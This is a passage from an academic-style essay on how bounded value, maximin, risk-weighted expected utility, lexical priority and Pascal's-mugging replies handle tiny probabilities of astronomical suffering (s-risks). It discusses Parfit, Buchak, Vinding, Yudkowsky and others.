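A limit may be more plausible for happiness than for suffering, but Parfit found that limiting only the value of happiness leads to what he called the Ridiculous Conclusion. In a vast population, everyone could have a much better life than ours that still includes some intense suffering. If the value of extra happiness has reached its limit while the badness of suffering keeps growing, then with enough people this population is worse than ten billion people living as we do now.

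As a possible solution, Parfit considered the view that suffering in an extra life does not make the world worse if that life is worth living, because the good in it makes up for the suffering. Only suffering in lives not worth living would then count without limit. He then imagined a population in which nearly everyone has a wonderful life, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes their life not worth living. If the population is large enough, the suffering of these few people still outweighs the limited value of everyone else's happiness.

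Because Parfit's limit applies to each period separately, the result also depends on when people live. Suppose that a group of ten billion people has 1,000 units of happiness, that a curve like *D* limits the value of happiness in any century to 1,000 units, and that the one unlucky person in the group counts for one unit of badness. If 10,000 such groups live in the same century, their happiness has a value of almost 1,000 units and their suffering counts for 10,000 units of badness, for a total of about −9,000. If each group lives in a different century, the curve gives each group's happiness a value of 500 units, against one unit of badness, for a total of about 5 million. The total for the same lives therefore changes from very bad to very good when they are spread across centuries. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion and could not believe it.

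(A separate limit for each galaxy, instead of each century, would have a similar problem if it applied only to happiness. The value of the same lives would depend on where people lived.)

Decades later, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) still thought that one could not plausibly apply diminishing value to bad lives or restrict it to good ones. He therefore preferred a view without diminishing value, on which each extra life worth living always adds something, but enough people with a high quality of life are better than any number whose lives are much less good.

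The asymmetry matters even more under risk. Suppose the best possible future is worth a million units and suffering has no limit. A 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of 10<sup>27</sup> units of suffering has an expected badness of 10 million, which is ten times the value of a guaranteed utopia. An agent who must accept both or neither should give up the utopia. No improvement to the good future could change this, because its value is already at the limit. If the value of good futures had no limit either, a good enough future would outweigh the risk.

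*The Saturation View* gives a more extreme example. If there is no limit on how bad suffering can be, then a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering can be better than a guaranteed billion billion galaxies of bliss combined with a one in Graham's number chance of lives slightly worse than nothing, provided there would be enough of those lives. Graham's number is far too large to write out in ordinary notation.

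The worst futures can dominate expected value even when their odds are fairly ordinary. *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this with a view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad. In its example, the best feasible future has a value of 1, extinction 0 and the worst feasible future −10,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future then cancels out a near-certain chance of the best. The essay notes that such views may favour human extinction, since extinction would remove both possibilities.

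People who prioritise suffering may not see this as an objection. *The weight of suffering* (2022) presents an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it, and discusses whether to accept that conclusion. One premise is that adding good lives, however many, makes things worse if enough lives not worth living are added with them. The other is that, for some number of terrible lives, no number of slightly bad lives would be worse. Someone convinced by this argument would already accept that some horrors outweigh any utopia. They would still have to decide how much to sacrifice for a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of preventing one, and an upper limit on happiness would not help them decide.

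### Limiting both

*The Saturation View* finds that setting no limit on how bad suffering can be brings back fanaticism and much of what the limit was supposed to prevent. By default, it therefore limits both positive and negative value. The lower limit may be much further from zero than the upper one, in which case a large and varied enough population of suffering people would outweigh any number of good lives.

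*No Easy Eutopia* leans the other way. It considers two methods of combining good and bad. With separate aggregation, we apply one curve to the total good and another to the total bad, and then subtract. With joint aggregation, we subtract first and apply a curve to the result. Suppose that the curves have a limit of 2 units on each side, and compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and no bad:

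| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate aggregation | 1.67 − 0.67 = 1.00 | 1.43 | 5 good, 0 bad |
| Joint aggregation | *D*(9) = 1.64 | 1.43 | 10 good, 1 bad |

Under separate aggregation, small amounts of suffering matter a lot in a good future. If a utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the upper limit on value, and the badness of suffering has the same limit, then a civilisation spread across the reachable universe loses more than half of its possible value if it contains one star system's worth of misery. Such small amounts matter less under joint aggregation, but a tiny change can still have a large effect when good and bad are balanced. A million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of bad cancel out, and adding one utopia around a single star makes the whole future mostly great.

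A lower limit on value causes problems whether goods and bads are aggregated separately or jointly. With separate aggregation, an agent in a world already full of suffering could add any amount more for a small amount of good. With joint aggregation, the agent could accept an even chance of adding any amount of suffering for an even chance of cancelling the suffering that already exists. Suppose badness is limited to 10,000 units and the world contains a million units of suffering. Adding infinite suffering would increase badness by only 99 units, while cancelling the existing suffering would reduce it by 9,901, so the agent should take the gamble even with a nearly 99% chance of losing. *No Easy Eutopia* concludes that the least implausible bounded views are perhaps those that aggregate separately and have no meaningful lower limit, which are also the views on which rare horrors can outweigh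 any good.

*The Saturation View* calls the first difficulty the "cheap suffering" problem and considers its treatment of highly negative worlds the strongest argument against its own proposal. It replies that every view with a lower limit has similar trouble if agents maximise expected value. Suppose someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. They can do nothing or choose an act that creates one barely good life in the first case and a trillion suffering lives in the second. If the universe in the second case is close enough to the lower limit, they maximise expected value by choosing the act. The draft concludes that we must accept cheap suffering, accept fanaticism or stop maximising expected value.

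The paper's own version of the limit takes variety into account, so there are fewer cases in which additional suffering adds little to the total badness. On this view, the value of an experience depends on how many very similar experiences exist, so the thousandth copy of a joy adds less than the first. If suffering works in the same way, a hell in which everyone endures a different torment is worse than one in which everyone endures an identical copy of the worst of those torments. MacAskill has this intuition but finds it less clear than the corresponding one about happiness.

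On this view, copying the same suffering mind a million times would be far less bad than it seems. That is an awkward consequence for s-risks, because many of the scenarios that worry s-risk researchers involve vast numbers of simulated minds, which could easily be near-copies of one another. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of suffering, each with a limit of 1,000 units, and that different kinds don't affect one another. If the million units in option 2 are spread evenly over all the kinds, preventing that catastrophe has an expected value of 500, well above the 91 for preventing 100 units of one kind in option 1. If they are all of one kind, the expected value falls to 1.

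Variety does help with the problem of remote suffering, because the experiences of aliens or ancient Egyptians affect the agent's choice only if they resemble the ones at stake. But if the universe is infinite, every kind of experience may already have occurred infinitely often. On the simplest version of the view, preventing suffering would then make no difference at all. *The Saturation View* leans towards a version in which it makes an infinitely small difference, which is enough to break ties.

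Another suggestion in the draft is to set the lower limit astronomically high, so that additional suffering counts for little only in worlds so extreme that our intuitions about them may be unreliable. But s-risks are risks of such worlds. With a single limit of 10<sup>15</sup> units for all suffering, the agent ranks option 2 first and option 3 last. If a catastrophe of 10<sup>24</sup> units is already under way, though, another million units add only 10<sup>−12</sup> to the total badness. Raising the limit to 10<sup>24</sup> would make those million units add 250,000, but the agent would then rank option 3 first.

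## Maximin, risk aversion and absolute priority for the worst case

A limit on how bad suffering can be makes the worst outcomes count for less than their size suggests, but some people think they should count for more than expected value theory allows. Under that theory, the catastrophe in option 3 matters a great deal at a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>, but at 10<sup>−100</sup> its expected suffering would be only 10<sup>−76</sup> units. People who say that we should focus on the worst case can hold different views, with quite different consequences. Some mean only that the worst case accounts for a lot of expected suffering. Others mean that it matters however unlikely it is, that we should be averse to risk, or that extreme suffering takes priority over everything milder.

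### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. An agent who follows it chooses option 3, because options 1 and 2 both leave the catastrophe of 10<sup>24</sup> units possible. The agent would make the same choice if the catastrophe's probability were 10<sup>−100</sup>, because the rule does not take probabilities into account.

Maximin gives very little support to people who worry about s-risks, even though it might seem like the ideal rule for them, because real projects make catastrophes less likely but not impossible. Suppose a project would cut the chance of the largest catastrophe from 1 in 2 to 1 in a billion. The worst possible outcome would stay the same, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the project to doing nothing. The agent would even choose option 1 over the project if the 100 units would otherwise add to the suffering in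 the catastrophe, because option 1 would then make the worst outcome very slightly less bad.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, compares this "classic" form of maximin with a version he calls leximin. If two options have the same worst outcome with the same probability, a leximin agent compares the next-worst outcomes, and so on until the options differ. If only the probability of the worst outcome differs, the agent prefers the option that makes it less likely. This gives the agent a reason to support the project, but it also lets tiny differences decide the choice. If the catastrophes in options 2 and 3 could not happen together, the agent would prefer lowering the 10<sup>−20</sup> risk by one part in a trillion to removing the 1 in 1,000 risk.

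### Rawls's conditions and Harsanyi's objection

The best-known defence of maximin is more limited. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that maximin was a sensible rule for that choice, but he did not recommend it for every choice under uncertainty. He thought it made sense under three conditions:

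- The person has good reason to put little trust in estimates of probability.
- They care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.

S-risks clearly meet the last condition. They partly meet the condition about probabilities, because published estimates are scarce and differ by orders of magnitude. But we can distrust an estimate and still have some information. We have much better reasons to worry about a future version of factory farming than about a stranger's magic powers, yet an agent who follows maximin has to treat them alike. Option 3 doesn't meet the condition about probabilities at all, because the agent knows its probability.

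The condition about a guaranteed minimum is the hardest to meet. Rawls thought his principles of justice would guarantee everyone a tolerable position in society. Nothing anyone can do now guarantees a future without astronomical suffering, so maximin offers no acceptable minimum. The sacrifice may not be trivial either. Someone who thinks extra happiness unimportant could give up a chance of utopia without much regret, but option 3 leaves 100 units of certain suffering in place.

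The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin has absurd implications even when the stakes are ordinary. In his example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but getting to Chicago means flying, and the plane might crash. If they consider that possibility and no equally bad outcome in New York, maximin requires them to take the bad job, however safe the flight is. Harsanyi thought people should maximise expected utility instead, using their best estimates of the probabilities even when they have little evidence.

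Rawls replied that maximin was meant for choosing the basic structure of a society, not for small-scale decisions. Harsanyi answered that his examples had nothing to do with scale, and that it would be strange for the basic principles of morality to change with the number of people involved. Harsanyi seems right on this point. If a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of death is no reason to turn down a job, it is hard to see why the same chance of a larger disaster should decide a policy without anyone considering how much larger the disaster is.

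### Risk-weighted expected utility

A more moderate way to emphasise the worst outcomes is to take probabilities into account but give bad outcomes extra weight. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises a theory of this kind called risk-weighted expected utility. An agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that improvement. With outcomes ordered from worst to best, the formula is

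*u*<sub>1</sub> + *r*(*P*<sub>2</sub>)(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>) + *r*(*P*<sub>3</sub>)(*u*<sub>3</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub>) + …

Here *P*<sub>2</sub> is the probability of doing at least as well as the second-worst outcome, and so on. The function *r* represents the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², unlikely improvements get less weight than their probability, so the agent is risk-averse.

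Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of leading to a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than the stable job. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², it is worth only

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10,

and the agent takes the stable job. Buchak argues that this can be perfectly rational, because people with the same goals can reasonably differ over how much the worse possibilities should matter. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, defends the orthodox theory and argues that it can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's can.

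Now take a catastrophe of *x* units with probability *p*, and no suffering otherwise. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², its risk-weighted badness is

*x* − (1 − *p*)²*x* = (2*p* − *p*²)*x*

A 1 in 1,000 risk therefore gets a weight of 0.001999, just under double its probability. Option 2 would be better than option 1 even if its catastrophe contained a little over 50,000 units, while an agent who maximises expected value would require more than 100,000. This kind of risk aversion strengthens the case for working on unlikely catastrophes.

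Giving small risks double weight doesn't help an agent who wants to refuse option 3, because the 10<sup>−20</sup> risk gets double weight too. A more cautious agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>10</sup> would multiply both small probabilities by about ten. In both cases option 3 keeps its tenfold advantage over option 2.

(The extra weight also depends on how likely the catastrophe already is. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a slight reduction in a very small risk counts double, but the same reduction in a risk of 1 in 2 counts only as much as it does under expected value theory. In a risk of 9 in 10, it counts for a fifth as much.)

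To rank option 2 first and option 3 last, the agent would have to give smaller chances of disaster proportionally less weight. For instance, if a disaster with probability *p* gets a weight of *p*<sup>1.2</sup>, option 2 prevents the equivalent of 251 units, option 1 prevents 100 and option 3 prevents one. But in Buchak's terms this agent is risk-inclined, since they give the worst outcomes less weight than their probability, and it would be odd to recommend that attitude as caution. The agent is still a negative fanatic, because if the catastrophe in option 3 contained more than 10<sup>26</sup> units, it would outweigh the certain harm in option 1.

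Beckstead and Thomas show that this holds in general. As long as every probability above zero gets some positive weight and utility has no limit, a large enough outcome can make up for any weight, however small. They add that tail discounting can be seen as an extreme version of Buchak's theory, in which outcomes at either end get only an infinitesimal weight.

Easwaran extends the theory in the opposite direction by giving the worst outcome infinite weight. An agent who does this compares the worst outcomes first, as in maximin, but can still compare options with the same worst outcome. One of his weighting functions is −log(1 − *w*), where *w* is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one. With this function, if the only possibilities are a catastrophe and no suffering, halving the chance of the catastrophe is worth the same whether it starts at 1 in 10 or at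 10<sup>−20</sup>. Under expected value theory, halving the larger chance is worth 10<sup>19</sup> times as much.

### Averaging over the worst fraction

Another possible rule judges each option by the average suffering in a fixed fraction of its outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Banks use a similar measure, called expected shortfall, to estimate how much they might lose in a bad year. If the fraction is 100%, the rule is the same as expected value, and as the fraction shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches maximin. A rule based on the worst 1% ignores all other outcomes, unlike tail shares, which measure how much of the total expected suffering is in the worst 1%.

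The next table considers each harm separately and shows how much weighted suffering each option prevents.

| Rule | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 100 | 1,999 | 20,000 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 100 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Average over the worst 10<sup>−10</sup> | 100 | 1 million | 10<sup>14</sup> |
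| Maximin | 100 | 1 million | 10<sup>24</sup> |

All five rules rank option 3 first. Averaging over the worst 1% multiplies the weight of both unlikely catastrophes by 100, which makes option 1 look negligible but doesn't change how options 2 and 3 compare. With a much smaller fraction, option 3 does even better, because option 2's catastrophe already fills nearly all of that fraction and can't gain more weight.

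The rule also has a serious fault of its own because it ignores how bad outcomes are outside the worst 1%. Suppose one policy has a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units of suffering and a 98% chance of causing none, while a second has the same 2% chance but causes 999 units in all other cases. The average over the worst 1% is 1,000 for both, so an agent who follows the rule would be indifferent between them. Classic maximin has the same kind of fault. Easwaran argues that a reasonable rule must give every outcome some weight, so that improving any possible outcome makes the option better.

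### Infinite disvalue

Some people give the worst cases priority because of the kind of suffering they contain, believing that no number of stubbed toes could be as bad as prolonged torture. Philosophers call such views lexical because they rank options the way alphabetical order ranks words. Options are compared first by how much extreme suffering they contain, and by milder suffering only if there is a tie.

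If every stubbed toe is equally bad, an agent who maximises expected utility and measures badness with a single number must treat torture as infinitely bad to rank it worse than any number of stubbed toes. Any chance of torture then outweighs any finite loss, as in Martin Smith's example of the drive to the pharmacy.

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a further problem with treating an outcome as infinitely bad. A doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which have a 1 in 5, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have the same expected utility, so the doctor may choose any of them. In the same way, if an s-risk were infinitely bad, lowering its probability from 1 in 2 to 1 in a billion would not improve expected utility.

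Smith follows Chad Lee-Stronach in solving this second problem by measuring utility along more than one dimension. The agent calculates the expected amounts of extreme and mild suffering separately and compares extreme suffering first, so the doctor chooses the safest drug. But any chance of extreme suffering, however small, still outweighs any amount of mild suffering. A 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of one minute of torture adds to expected extreme suffering, while a headache for everyone alive does not, so the agent must prefer the headaches.

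This goes further than negative fanaticism, which requires a larger horror as the probability shrinks. Here one minute of torture is enough at any probability above zero. But the priority has this effect only when extreme suffering is at stake on just one side of the comparison. If the harms in options 1, 2 and 3 all consist of extreme suffering, the agent compares their expected amounts in the usual way and again chooses option 3.

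Smith would let the agent ignore some tiny risks so that they don't determine the choice, but he would identify these by how abnormal an outcome is instead of how improbable. This may not help with option 3. A run of 66 heads is extremely improbable but arguably no more abnormal than any other sequence of 66 flips, so if the catastrophe depended on such a run, the agent might still have to take it into account.

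Infinite amounts of suffering raise a similar problem even for people who reject lexical views. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who accepts fanaticism must give infinite outcomes priority. According to negative fanaticism, for any certain finite amount of suffering and any probability above zero, some larger finite amount at that probability is worse than the certain amount. Infinite suffering at the same probability is at least as bad as that larger amount, so it is also worse than the certain amount. A negative fanatic could therefore ignore infinite suffering only if they were certain it was impossible. The usual definition of an s-risk does not require infinite suffering, so people can work on s-risks without relying on this argument, but a negative fanatic can't easily avoid it.

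### Priority without an abrupt break

A common objection to lexical views uses a sequence of pains from torture to a stubbed toe, each slightly milder than the last. Enough of each pain seems worse than the one before it. If so, enough stubbed toes would be worse than torture. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of lexical views appear to need a point in the sequence where one pain is worse than any amount of the next, even though the next is almost as intense.

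In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) replies with a result by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. We can arrange four harms from mildest to worst: one stubbed toe, one second of torment, two seconds and three seconds. No step is absolute, because enough instances of each harm can be worse than one instance of the next, yet no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds of torment.

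One way to get this pattern is to limit the total badness of mild pain but not of torment. For example, let each second of torment have a badness of 1 and *n* stubbed toes a badness of 2.5*n* / (*n* + 1,000), which never reaches 2.5. This removes the most extreme consequence of lexical views, since a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of three seconds of torment has an expected badness of 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup>, far less than that of a single stubbed toe. But ordinary negative fanaticism remains, because at the same probability, about eight trillion years of torment would outweigh any number of stubbed toes.

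The reply also violates separability. If some number of stubbed toes, *k*, is worse than one second of torment whatever else happens, then 3*k* stubbed toes should be worse than three separate seconds. This is false on Vinding's view, so the badness of a stubbed toe must depend on how many others there are.

Vinding allows a version in which the torment must be continuous and happen to one person. This version can keep separability between people, but then the abrupt break returns. If *k* stubbed toes are worse than one person's two seconds of torment, then however many people suffer for two seconds each, some number of stubbed toes is worse. But no number of stubbed toes is as bad as one person's three continuous seconds of torment, so those three seconds must be worse than two seconds each for any number of people.

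In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley describes a similar dilemma for lexical views about good lives. They imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that a great many populations are impossible to rank. He argues that views on which quantity can always make up for quality also face a comparable dilemma.

Some defenders accept an abrupt break but try to make it less surprising. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, argues that the threshold should depend on how intense an experience is, not on its physical cause. Critics can make a threshold look silly by placing it at the exact temperature of a hot object, but a small rise in temperature might produce a large change in experience. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that most people already accept one abrupt step, since they think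 a very slightly bad experience is worse than any number of neutral ones, even though the difference between them is tiny.

Others object that people judge torture to be worse than any number of mild pains only because they can't imagine very large numbers. In *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, Vinding raises the opposite concern, that people may fail to appreciate how intense suffering can be. Both biases seem likely, which is a good reason to distrust confident judgements on either side.

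### Extreme suffering in practice

Defenders also argue that absolute priority looks less strange once we account for uncertainty. The philosopher Michael Huemer objected that it would make us devote all our resources to a narrow range of activities. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, answers that reducing extreme suffering requires many kinds of work, and that we often can't tell who is suffering extremely. Severe depression may not look very bad from the outside, and a patient who wakes during surgery may appear unconscious.

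He imagines a choice between helping a billion small animals, each with a 10% chance of being able to suffer extremely, and a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. If we care about expected extreme suffering, we should help the smaller animals, because in expectation they include 100 million beings capable of it, compared with 510,000 among the larger ones. If we rounded each probability to 0 or 1, we would help the larger animals instead.

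The same reasoning removes some of the strangest consequences of lexical views. Suppose that one apparent headache in a million is really an episode of extreme suffering. Preventing an apparent headache then prevents a millionth of an episode in expectation, far more than removing a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of a single episode would. Suffering that looks mild almost always carries some risk of being extreme, so in practice the agent rarely has to let everyone have a headache to remove a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of torture.

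But this reply turns the lexical view into expected value theory applied to extreme suffering, with all of that theory's problems. If option 3 involved 10<sup>24</sup> such episodes, it would prevent 10,000 in expectation, as many as preventing ten billion headaches would. Vinding thinks expected value should be an important guide but not the only one, particularly when the probabilities are unreliable. In option 3, however, the probability is known.

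### Risks that we impose on others

Knutsson gives a different reason for special concern about extreme suffering that does not depend on giving it infinite weight. He draws on the ethics of risk, in which it matters who creates a risk, who bears it and whether they consent, and who benefits. A driver may be justified in slightly increasing the danger to pedestrians to get a badly injured person to hospital, but the same risk would be much harder to justify if its only purpose were to make someone's pleasure more intense.

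He thinks settling space to create vast numbers of happy beings resembles the second case. The victims could not consent, and they would probably not be the people who benefited, since a terrible future and a wonderful one would contain different individuals. He concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or create happy lives should generally avoid raising the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. This position gives special weight to bad outcomes without adopting maximin, and under it a risk can be wrong to take even if the expected benefit outweighs it.

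These considerations apply more clearly to creating risks than to deciding which existing risks to reduce. All three options in the example prevent suffering, and none exposes anyone to danger for someone else's pleasure. Knutsson expects the main objection to s-risk work to be that some other problem should come first, and his account of consent and benefit does not settle whether one should come before option 3. The people who would suffer the 100 certain units have not agreed to bear them for the sake of a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance either.

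## Threats, muggers and money pumps

In the three options, the harms have fixed probabilities. Someone making a threat, however, can tailor their claims to the agent's decision rule. If the agent sets no limit on how bad suffering can be, a mugger may be able to take their money just by threatening a large enough amount of it. Agents who ignore small probabilities can resist that mugger, but a trader who knows their threshold can sell them something they already have.

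### How quickly belief has to fall

Suppose a mugger threatens to make *N* people suffer one unit each unless the agent hands over money that would otherwise prevent one unit. Let the agent's credence in the threat be *k*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup>. Here *k* is their credence in a threat against one person, and *a* measures how quickly their belief falls as the number of victims rises. The expected suffering from refusing is

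*N* × *k*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> = *kN*<sup>1 − *a*</sup>

The table shows this amount when *k* is 1 in 1,000.

| | 1 victim | 1 million victims | 10<sup>24</sup> victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1/2 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 billion |
| *a* = 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| *a* = 2 | 0.001 | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−27</sup> |

If *a* is below 1, the expected suffering grows without limit as the number of victims rises, so the mugger can always get the money by threatening enough of them. He needs more than a million victims when *a* is 1/2 and more than 10<sup>30</sup> when *a* is 0.9, but he can name either number easily. If *a* is exactly 1, the number makes no difference and the agent keeps the money. If *a* is above 1, larger threats matter less than smaller ones.

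In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, one reader argued that the threat would still be serious if the chance that the mugger was telling the truth were only one in the square root of *N*. This case is in the top row of the table. Unlimited disvalue therefore exposes an agent to muggers only if the agent's belief in the threat also falls too slowly as *N* grows.

An agent could choose a formula that makes the probability fall fast enough as the promised reward grows, but this can look like an excuse. Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue by having Pascal try it. He puts the chance of receiving *x* promised days of bliss at less than one in *x* million, so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day to him. The mugger replies that whenever he promises *x* days, 2<sup>*x*</sup> colleagues silently promise the same.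 The total number of days promised now grows exponentially with *x*, while Pascal's belief in each promise still falls only in inverse proportion to *x*.

Pascal had assumed that the mugger would probably promise only a few days, with a chance of 1 in 2<sup>*x*</sup> for a promise of *x*. Even so, the expected total is now infinite, and it stays infinite when he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to account for his doubt that the colleagues are serious. He could switch to a formula that falls exponentially, but the mugger asks what reason he has to do so, apart from wanting to keep his wallet.

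### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed an independent reason, which Yudkowsky explains in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Very few people can ever decide what happens to *N* others. Suppose at most ten people can be responsible for any one event, and at most ten events can settle any one person's fate. Someone picked at random then has at most a 100 in *N* chance of deciding the fate of *N* people. Before looking at any evidence, we should therefore give such claims a probability proportional to 1/*N*, so *a* is 1. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty".

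(Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself, so counting people doesn't help there. But Yudkowsky notes that the argument also works for points in a network of causes, which would presumably let us count each day separately.)

His main objection is that the penalty can prevent people from believing well-supported claims. He imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives. A googol is 10<sup>100</sup>, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros. The agent's credence starts at one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street scream. To overcome such a low credence, the agent would need at least a googol bits of evidence, which is more than any human could take in. The agent therefore goes on believing that the mugger will save nobody.

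A few days later, a colleague discovers simple equations that exactly fit all the data on dark energy. If the equations are true, our descendants could create a googolplex people, and people alive today could affect whether they do. The agent has to reject the equations too.

An agent who accepts the penalty can still act on evidence. Suppose seeing the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The agent's credence then rises from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*, so paying saves a billion lives in expectation. In the formula, evidence raises *k* while *a* stays at 1, so the importance of an offer depends on the evidence for it, not on how many lives the mugger says are at stake.

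Yudkowsky finds this better than ignoring the sky but still suspicious, because the agent pays while almost certain that paying does no good. He would rather conclude that his starting credence had been wrong. He admits that this is incoherent by strict Bayesian standards but defends it as sensible for reasoners with limited computing power. The mugger would have to actually produce the evidence, not just ask someone to imagine it.

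The penalty is much less of an obstacle to claims on the scale of the known universe. Yudkowsky assumes, as a very rough figure, that the future could contain 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life. The starting probability of being among the hundred billion humans who could affect it is then about 10<sup>−68</sup>, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He thinks that looking around a room provides enough, because very few beings in such a future would have the experiences of someone on early Earth. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 80 bits to believe that someone has power over 10<sup>24</sup> people. The penalty therefore gives us little reason to dismiss s-risks just because of their size.

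The leverage penalty does not solve the problem by itself. If the agent's credence is exactly 1/*N*, paying five dollars to save *N* lives saves one life in expectation, which is a very good price. The agent could even bargain down to a penny for *N*/500 lives, which would also save one life in expectation. If the agent adds up the expected value of such offers for every possible *N*, each offer adds one life, so the total is infinite. Yudkowsky would therefore combine the leverage penalty with a penalty for complexity, like the one in Solomonoff induction.

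The online post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends a blunter version, in which we are extremely confident that muggers are lying or mistaken. It presents this as the most promising way to justify refusing to pay, given the results of Beckstead and Thomas. It concedes that agents whose credence falls as the stakes rise might still take some long shots. Option 3 is one such long shot, because the agent already knows its probability.

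### Many muggers

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, a stranger points out that someone else in the alley might give Pascal the same 1,000 quadrillion days for refusing the mugger. The mugger mentioned one remote possibility and left out its opposites. If every remote reward for paying has an equally large and likely counterpart for refusing, the rewards cancel out and Pascal can keep his wallet. This "many muggers" reply adapts the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. It doesn't depend on a particular formula, a probability threshold or any change to expected value theory.

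They add that the demand is evidence against the mugger's story, because a being with such powers probably wouldn't need Pascal's wallet. If such a being is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary stranger to attempt a mugging like this, hearing the offer should lower Pascal's credence from 10<sup>−16</sup> to about 10<sup>−19</sup>.

As in Yudkowsky's original case, though, finite stakes cancel out only if the expected harms of paying and refusing match almost perfectly. Suppose the chance that the mugger harms 10<sup>24</sup> people is 10<sup>−16</sup> if the agent refuses and 0.1% lower if the agent pays. The difference is only 10<sup>−19</sup>, but paying still prevents harm to 100,000 people in expectation. Yudkowsky thinks the mugger's words alone should make one possibility slightly more likely than the other. One commenter on his 2007 post suggested that people keep their word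 more often than chance would predict. Another replied that this doesn't apply to someone with such an obvious incentive to lie.

Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal himself has no reason to expect more from one set of possibilities than from the other. They accept that if he did have such a reason, perhaps he should pay. Ignorance can justify treating the two sets as equal only until some evidence favours one of them, and when *N* is this large, very slight evidence is enough.

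In many other cases we do have such evidence. Hiller and Hasan agree that we should count the slight chance that a car journey worsens climate change, because the journey is more likely to make things worse than better. The mugger might knock Pascal out at any of countless instants, each with a negligible probability, but stepping back makes all of them less likely. If a kidnapper has always killed hostages after a refusal and released them after payment, we have evidence that paying helps. Option 2 has no equally likely counterpart either, since removing a known risk just makes a catastrophe less likely.

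Hiller and Hasan say their reply affects arguments about the far future only where the risks are symmetrical, and they think some are. The reply is therefore useful against empty threats and speculative s-risks that we have no idea how to influence, but it does not justify ignoring a well-supported chance of 10<sup>−20</sup>.

Their Pascal raises a doubt that bears on option 3. If he saw a coin land heads 50 times in a row, he would be more worried that he was mad or living in a faulty simulation than excited about his winnings. An agent who saw 66 heads in a row might have the same worry, and might doubt that the coin still determined anything. The example rules out this doubt by stipulating the probability, but the doubt is still a reason to think that nobody will ever face exactly that choice.

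### A mugger and a long shot

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek asks why it seems reasonable to refuse a mugger but not to refuse an ordinary long shot of equal expected value. In his first case, a shifty man offers to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension in return for pocket change. In the second, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children. For the same pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would walk away from the man but pay the warlord.

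He thinks the difference is how much of our understanding of the world we would have to give up. Snow in Los Angeles would be surprising, but magic between dimensions would overturn much of what we believe about the laws of nature. He first proposes that we may ignore any outcome far enough from our best model of the world.

This goes wrong when we are unsure which theory is correct. Suppose someone gives 49% credence to each of two theories and 2% to a third. The two main theories predict different events, and each event is extremely far-fetched according to the other theory. The third theory's event is only moderately far-fetched according to both. In Kaczmarek's example, the third event has an average distance of about 98, and the other two are at about 102 each. If the cut-off is 100, the person may ignore both likely events and bet everything on the one the 2% theory predicts.

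Kaczmarek therefore counts an outcome as outlandish only if we give hardly any combined credence to the models it requires. On his view, we may ignore such outcomes but don't have to. Combining the credences stops a sceptic from making any outcome outlandish by dividing its models more finely. But "hardly any" is another threshold, and he gives no figure for it.

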